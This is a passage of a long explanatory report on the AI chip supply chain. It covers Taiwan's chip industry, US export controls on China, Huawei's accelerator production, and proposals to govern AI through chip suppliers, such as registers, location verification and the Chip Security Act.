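Stockpiling works well for parts like Nexperia's, which are cheap, take up little space and stay useful for years. For a carmaker that builds 4 million cars a year, each with 500 two-cent components, six months' supply would cost about $20 million, a fiftieth of what the shortage cost Honda. Carmakers had run down their stocks to save money, and probably saved much less than they later lost.

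AI accelerators are much harder to stockpile. Three months' supply of Nvidia's data center products would cost about $108 billion at the current rate of sales. The stockpile would also lose value quickly, because computing performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. After a year in a warehouse, the chips would offer a third less performance for their price than new ones, a loss of about $36 billion. And while chips are scarce, storing three months' production would leave data centers with 20 percent less capacity than they could have had, which is the kind of loss the stockpile is supposed to prevent.

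Taiwan would gain more from stockpiling what its factories consume. It plans to raise its minimum natural gas storage from 11 days to 14 in 2027, and TSMC can hold larger stocks of chemicals, gases and spare parts. These measures would help in a short crisis, such as the loss of a few natural gas shipments, but would not keep the factories open through a blockade of several months.

### Does its importance protect Taiwan?

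Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield", a term the journalist Craig Addison popularized in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. The argument is that China won't attack because its economy needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will help defend the island because it needs them too. DW reports that chips account for about a fifth of Taiwan's economy, and describes them as both the basis of the shield and a chokepoint for everyone else.

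China would also gain little by capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. And Bloomberg estimated that a blockade would shrink China's economy by about 9 percent in the first year, compared with about 3 percent for the United States.

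But most of that damage would come from broken trade with the rest of the world, which China would risk whether or not Taiwan made chips. China's leaders also see Taiwan as a matter of national unity, and may accept a large economic loss to settle it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main customer for its gas. American export controls weaken the argument further, because China loses less by cutting off chips it isn't allowed to buy.

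US protection is also uncertain. The United States badly needs Taiwan's chips, which gives it a reason to defend the island but also a reason to press for a settlement that keeps the factories running, even on terms that are bad for Taiwan. China could try to exploit this with a partial blockade that threatens the chip supply without cutting it off.

Some people in Taiwan worry that factories in Arizona will weaken the shield. If the United States could get all the chips it needed at home, it would have one less reason to help Taiwan. The United States is a long way from that, since research, packaging and most wafer production are still in Taiwan. It also had reasons to support Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, including the island's position between Japan and the Philippines. The chip industry probably makes China more cautious, but its effect is impossible to measure, because there could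 be many reasons why a war hasn't happened.

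## Export controls on China and the second supply chain they encouraged

Chinese companies can't freely buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted those sales with export controls, rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Netherlands and Japan have joined it in restricting sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

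### Why a few companies are enough

Export controls usually leak because buyers can find another seller. AI chips have so few suppliers that American officials need very little help from other governments to restrict their export. Nvidia and AMD are American, TSMC makes the chips for both, three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only ASML makes EUV machines.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology or equipment. TSMC can't run a leading-edge factory without American machines. In 2020 the US government used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese phone and network equipment company that designs Ascend accelerators.

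The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

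A government that controls chip exports can refuse a license or demand to know who the customer is. But chip controls work slowly. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can't send messages over it the next day, while a data center that can't buy new accelerators keeps the ones it has, so the controls only limit its growth. That gives the target time to build a replacement, and Farrell and Newman expected states to look for ways around hubs that others used against them.

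### Chips designed to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They covered fast accelerators, American chipmaking equipment and design software, and Chinese AI chip designers' access to foreign foundries (Grunewald and Phenicie, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, 2023).

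The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip's speed as trillions of operations per second times the length of the numbers in bits. In 2022, a chip needed an export license if it scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by dropping the connection-speed test.

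Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a low score but fast memory. That made it weak for training models but useful for running them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself in July.

| Chip | Speed score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
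| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Legal without a license until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse a license |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | Chinese chip, for comparison |

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The deal's legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia said later that month that the government had not published a rule to put the deal into effect.

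The deal hardly mattered in practice. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, though the restrictions were in force for most of that quarter. In the next quarter it sold only about $50 million worth because the Chinese government was discouraging purchases, so the deal's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

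### Dutch and Japanese machines, and Korean memory

A ban on chips gives a country a strong reason to make its own, so the United States also restricted chipmaking equipment. It couldn't do this well alone, because a Chinese factory that lost access to American etching machines could buy similar ones from Tokyo Electron, and the most important lithography machines were made outside the United States.

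After months of negotiations, Japan announced controls on key equipment and materials in May 2023, and the Netherlands announced controls on equipment a month later, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Its new rules added ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which use an older technology than EUV and print through a film of water. In September 2024 it extended the licence requirement to two older immersion models. Japan's rules also cover lithography equipment, and Japan's Nikon is ASML's main competitor in immersion machines.

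Under these controls, Chinese factories kept the machines they had and could still buy many older models. China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024. The Chinese foundry SMIC used immersion lithography machines to make 7-nanometer chips, printing the finest layers in several passes.

The United States began restricting HBM sales to China only in December 2024. The same package included the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which extended American authority over foreign-made tools. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had by then stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's accelerators.

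### A 25 percent duty on the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is from the generation before Blackwell, but its processing performance is more than six times that of the H20 and about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS now considers applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

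- Its total shipments of the product to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

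The laboratory test also helps the government collect its money, because chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before going to China. When they enter, they incur the 25 percent duty introduced in January, which covers the H200 and the MI325X, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). Importers can often reclaim American duties on goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that they can't reclaim this one. The duty therefore works much like an export tax.

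### How many H200s China received

Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million accelerators to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies.

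An H200 has about the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so the approved chips would provide roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of what the world buys in a quarter, but as much as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

Most of the chips that BIS approved for China never arrived. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales were 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If the average price was around $27,000, Nvidia sold about 90,000 chips, a tenth of what BIS had approved.

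The Chinese government was a large part of the reason. In August it began admitting H200s under its own case-by-case import licenses, but it required companies to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The American rule made that difficult, because BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips going to China or Macau and presumes it will refuse licenses for a Chinese company's data center elsewhere. A company that obeyed both governments could use only a small part of its allowance.

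On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive six days later, had long argued for these sales. Nvidia isn't known to have resumed shipments.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could also legally rent American accelerators over the internet. A company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips, a Chinese customer could use them without receiving any.

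In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict remote access to American AI technology (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centers abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries now have to identify their end users, and sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule took effect immediately, but companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licenses (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

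Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. That is 6 to 8 percent of the roughly $740 billion that Nvidia's growth forecast implies. Nvidia would lose much less if it could sell the same chips to other customers, which seems likely while supply is short.

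Some U.S.-headquartered companies that report to the government are exempt, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The rule may therefore help American hyperscalers win customers from local cloud companies in the five countries.

The rules in force in early December 2026 leave China with these options:

| What a Chinese company wants | Rule | What happens in practice |
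|---|---|---|
| Blackwell or newer chips in China | BIS presumes it will refuse | Some smuggling |
| H200s in China | American license, 25 percent duty, Chinese import license | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Its own advanced chips abroad | BIS presumes it will refuse | Companies rented instead |
| Rented chips abroad | New restrictions since November | Too early to tell |
| Foreign HBM | American license | Stockpiles and smuggling |
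| EUV machines | Dutch license | ASML has sold none to China |

### How much computing power is in China

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

That share is higher than the 5 percent of capacity that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips may explain much of the difference, since smugglers' customers don't report their purchases. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by then. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total capacity.

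That implies China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, of which 1.3 million were obtained legally or made domestically. If the 1.3 million figure is right, smuggled chips make up 18 percent of China's capacity at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 55 percent at the high end. The available evidence therefore can't establish whether smuggling is a modest source of China's computing power or its largest.

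Some of the suspected smuggling involves cloud companies. American officials are examining Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop cites reports that Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. The House committee says some of Nvidia's H200 applications named possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

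### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

Huawei is the main supplier in China's separate chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But the average Ascend is much slower than the average Nvidia chip. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much.

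SMIC can't make transistors as small as TSMC's. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million of them into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC probably won't get past the equivalent of 5 nanometers this decade. Huawei has cut the size of its processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably to get more working dies from each wafer, since larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

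Memory limits production even more. Epoch AI divides Huawei's expected output in 2026 by the memory each chip uses:

| Memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory, similar to a phone's | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM, mostly from CXMT | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Huawei also used TSMC processor dies in its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. The Chinese supply chain was therefore much less independent in 2025 than its production figures suggest.

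If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would be the product of two ratios:

advantage = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

Multiplying the two ratios for 2026 gives 73 × 2.7, or almost 200. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 as CXMT expands, but the second ratio to rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve. Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much as Huawei. Even if Huawei obtained smuggled HBM equal to ten times its whole domestic supply, its output in 2028 would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

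The gap is smaller by other measures. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often matters more for running models. Huawei also connects many more chips in a single system. One of its systems links 384, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 at the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress shows how China is rebuilding an AI* describes this as making up for weaker chips with larger systems.

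Software is still a problem. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese AI company DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, not counting networking between servers.

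Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will produce in 2026. But Horinger holds less than a tenth of a year's production of Huawei's Ascend chips, so its size is weak evidence of China's total capacity. Tencent's 150,000 licensed H200s would have given that one company almost twice Horinger's capacity.

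### Gallium, rare earths and refusing to buy

China also controls chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium and refines around 90 percent of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking equipment. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in August 2023, and it banned gallium exports to American buyers on December 3, 2024, a day after the United States announced its HBM controls.

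In April 2025 China required licenses to export seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In October it announced a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese license to sell certain goods abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value.

Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rule and the gallium ban for about a year. The United States suspended a new rule that applied its trade blacklist to companies half owned by firms already on it. China had therefore used its minerals to get relief from an American export control, though tariffs were also part of the bargain.

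This leverage may not last as long as ASML's. Other countries used to produce gallium, mostly as a by-product of refining aluminum ore, but stopped because Chinese gallium was cheaper. A government could pay for new plants and have them running in a few years, whereas no one knows how to build a competitor to ASML that quickly.

China also has power as a customer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20 chip. The regulator later told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, and officials told data centers with state funding to use Chinese accelerators. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's.

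### Do the controls preserve a lead or pay for a rival?

Supporters say the controls keep China short of computing power while AI is advancing quickly. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM, about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, is consistent with this.

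The Council also says even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is too pessimistic about Huawei's current production, because a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The estimate is roughly right for chips that use only Chinese HBM.

Supporters of the controls need to show that the controls caused the gap, since American companies have more money to spend and would have bought more chips anyway. The best evidence is the license applications. Chipmakers applied to send China 3.4 million accelerators within months, compared with the 2 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. Some requests were probably inflated, as they often are in a shortage, but even half that number would have nearly doubled China's capacity.

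Supporters of the controls also need to show that the gap limits what Chinese companies can do, and the evidence for that is mixed. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. So Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips, but the controls haven't stopped them from using enough of them to train good models. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

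Opponents say the controls guarantee customers for Huawei and will leave the United States without leverage once China has its own chips. Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The opponents are right only if the controls have sped up China's chip industry and American sales can slow it down.

Huawei's production nearly doubled in 2026, which is consistent with the argument that export controls encouraged a second supply chain. In August, a leaked transcript from DeepSeek's founder drew attention to claims about Chinese hardware, including the delivery company Meituan's claim that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is plausible. That many chips would be enough, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 much older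 ones. But 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips provide only about as much computing power as 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a small fraction of what xAI's Colossus 2 has.

However, China was spending heavily on chips long before 2022. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that Huawei and another Chinese company, Biren, had already announced accelerators that were in some respects competitive with Nvidia's A100. Both relied on foreign foundries, and the controls cut off their access. Huawei might well be a stronger competitor today if TSMC could still make its chips.

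The opponents' argument applies mainly to controls on finished accelerators, because those controls remove Huawei's competition. Controls on equipment and HBM make it harder for Huawei to produce its own chips. A government that wanted China to stay dependent would sell it accelerators and withhold the equipment to make them, which is close to what the United States tried with the H200. China mostly refused to buy. This is evidence against the idea that sales can keep China dependent, although opponents can reply that three years of controls had led China to avoid American suppliers.

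Next year should provide better evidence, because Huawei will have used up most of its foreign memory. If Huawei's output falls well below 1.5 million chips, the HBM controls are working. If output keeps growing without much smuggling, Chinese suppliers are catching up faster than Epoch AI expects.

### When the government earns from the sales

A 25 percent duty on $2.4 billion of chips is $600 million, or somewhat less if importers declared a lower value than the final price. That is about three times BIS's annual budget. If all the approved chips had shipped at $27,000 each, the government would have collected almost $6 billion.

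Revenue from the duty gives officials a reason to approve sales they would otherwise consider too risky. Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But his pressure doesn't show that revenue was the motive. Nvidia was lobbying for the licenses, and Trump had already announced the policy. The duty also goes to the Treasury, so BIS gains nothing from it directly, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips companies asked to sell.

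The November rule on remote access is limited evidence that the government will still give up sales for security reasons. The government never collected the duty on chips that went straight from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia, so restricting those sales cost it little revenue.

The duty could improve enforcement, because the government loses revenue on each smuggled chip and because sending licensed chips through an American laboratory creates a record of what Nvidia sold. But that record is useful only if officials check where the chips end up.

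Licensing H200 sales to China for a 25 percent share of the revenue is harder to defend to allies. Dutch and Japanese companies give up sales to China because the United States says those sales are dangerous, and their governments receive nothing in return. If the United States will license a risky product for a share of the revenue, the Dutch government can reasonably ask why ASML shouldn't sell more machines on similar terms. The United States can easily replace the H200 revenue, but it has no substitute for Dutch cooperation on lithography.

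## Governing AI through its chip suppliers

Export controls use the chip supply chain to keep computing power from certain countries. Some researchers want to use the supply chain to enforce rules about AI itself, such as a limit on the size of training runs. They call this compute governance.

Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through its chip suppliers in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers need data, algorithms and hardware, and hardware is the easiest to regulate. A data center with 100,000 AI chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide. A government can stop a buyer from getting chips more easily than it can stop people from copying an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their rated speed. Finally, very few companies make the chips, as Akimitsu also notes in summarizing the argument.

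Only part of this argument depends on concentration. A large data center would be just as visible if fifty companies made its chips, and inspectors could still count the chips. Withholding chips does depend on concentration, because a single supplier with enough spare capacity can undo a ban by refusing to comply. Suppose each supplier has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 86 percent with three suppliers (0.95³) but only 36 percent with twenty. Counting production is less vulnerable to a single refusal, since a government can still count 97 percent of output if a company that makes the other 3 percent refuses to report.

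Governments can regulate AI chips through their suppliers even if only one production step is concentrated, as long as every chip must go through that step. Nvidia probably supplies about 60 percent of new computing capacity, so a rule that only Nvidia enforced would miss the chips that Google and Amazon design. TSMC makes chips for all three companies, so a rule it enforced would cover nearly all accelerators outside China.

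### Counting chips at the factory

The least intrusive proposal is for manufacturers to report how many AI chips they make and for whom. They already keep these records to bill their customers, and the reports would not show how anyone uses the chips.

Packaging plants are a better place to count AI chips than wafer factories, because AI accelerators use most of the world's CoWoS packaging but only a small share of the world's leading-edge wafers.

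A government could also check one supplier's reports against another's. A B200 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 8 million stacks are enough for 1 million packages. But Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages pass their tests, so those packages could produce 650,000 to 950,000 working chips. For a more precise count, the government would need the plant's actual yield and proof of what happened to the failed packages.

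Chip manufacturers may not know who will end up with their chips. Huawei allegedly got more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that presumes a leading-edge chip is a restricted accelerator unless an approved designer or packaging company attests that it isn't.

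### A register of large holdings

Reports from chip factories go out of date when someone resells a chip. A register would instead require the owners of large data centers to report the chips they have. Five hyperscalers own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so their reports would cover most of it, though probably not the part that governments worry about most.

The United States briefly planned a register of this kind. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the speed of about 50,000 H100s running 8-bit operations. It also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

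The threshold for training runs was low relative to the one for data centers. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. A company could therefore train a model above the first threshold in a data center below the second, and a register of only the largest sites would miss that training run.

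### Checking where a chip is

A location check lets a regulator find out whether a chip is still roughly where its buyer said it would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip proves its identity by signing the reply with a secret key stored inside it.

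Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers from that server. The nearest Chinese province is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply to a server there within 19 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China.

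A chip can't seem closer to the server than it is, because its reply can't travel faster than physics allows. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. But even without deliberate delay, a chip can seem farther away than it is, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. If a chip is 300 kilometers from the server, the cable is 500 kilometers long and the equipment adds 2 milliseconds, the reply takes 7 milliseconds. That shows only that the chip is within 700 kilometers, which is precise enough in Malaysia but not in Taiwan. Taiwan is 160 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.6 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

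The remedy is more servers, closer to the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who expects Nvidia could add the feature through a firmware update with fairly little work. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise considers timing the most promising approach.

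The check has limits that more servers can't fix. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the check's best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. It also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, they still pass the check because they are where they should be. The method also depends on the secret key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer the check from somewhere else.

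### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The House's final version includes the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, and Congress was on track to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

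The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require timed location checks. The version the committee approved in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The budget office expects the work to require ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people couldn't visit many data centers, so the department would probably rely on automatic checks or companies' own statements.

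Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the March version's deadlines. The department has a year to require the first mechanisms. It has up to two years after the law passes to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, so those might not arrive for four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the audits need only be periodic. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, make some visits at short notice so that nobody can prepare for them. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip.

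The one-year deadline matters because the stock of chips is growing fast. At the recent growth rate, the world's computing capacity will rise from about 51 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 125 million a year later. If the Commerce Department took the full year, companies would have sold all of those chips before the requirement began.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can also show which country the chips are in. At the time, Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

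On November 30, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year alone.

Nvidia's location-tracking software combines information from the server with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers use it to prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement for emerging overseas cloud providers starts or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports the software uses, although other developers have demonstrated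 a timed location check on H100s.

The announcement weakened the industry's main technical argument against the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account. The episode shows a disadvantage of regulating a concentrated industry, since the company that knows best whether a rule is feasible would also have to obey it.

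### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia also objects on security grounds. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

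Supporters reply that a location check is not a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety, says the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. The Act therefore doesn't require a kill switch, but that clause wouldn't stop a company from building one, or stop another law from requiring one.

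The supporters are mostly right on the technical question. A chip can answer a timed message without accepting any other command, and the owner knows that the check exists. But any program that handles outside messages can contain mistakes, and Nvidia's container software has already had a flaw that let attackers take over servers. Such a flaw could do more damage in a mechanism with more power over the chip, so Nvidia's objection is weak against location checks but strong against remote shutdown.

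China has similar suspicions for different reasons. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking and shutdown features in the H20 in July 2025, and a year later Beijing condemned the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese company that bought American chips legally might have to let them send their location to American servers, and it couldn't easily confirm that they sent nothing else. Independent engineers could examine one version of the software, but Nvidia could change it with the next update.

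American lawmakers also see a benefit for foreign buyers. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee says that detecting smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to friendly countries. A Malaysian cloud company might gladly accept a location check to get a license sooner.

### Hardware that proves or limits how it is used

Enforcing rules about AI training requires information about what chips are doing, which is far more sensitive than information about where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to get it. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

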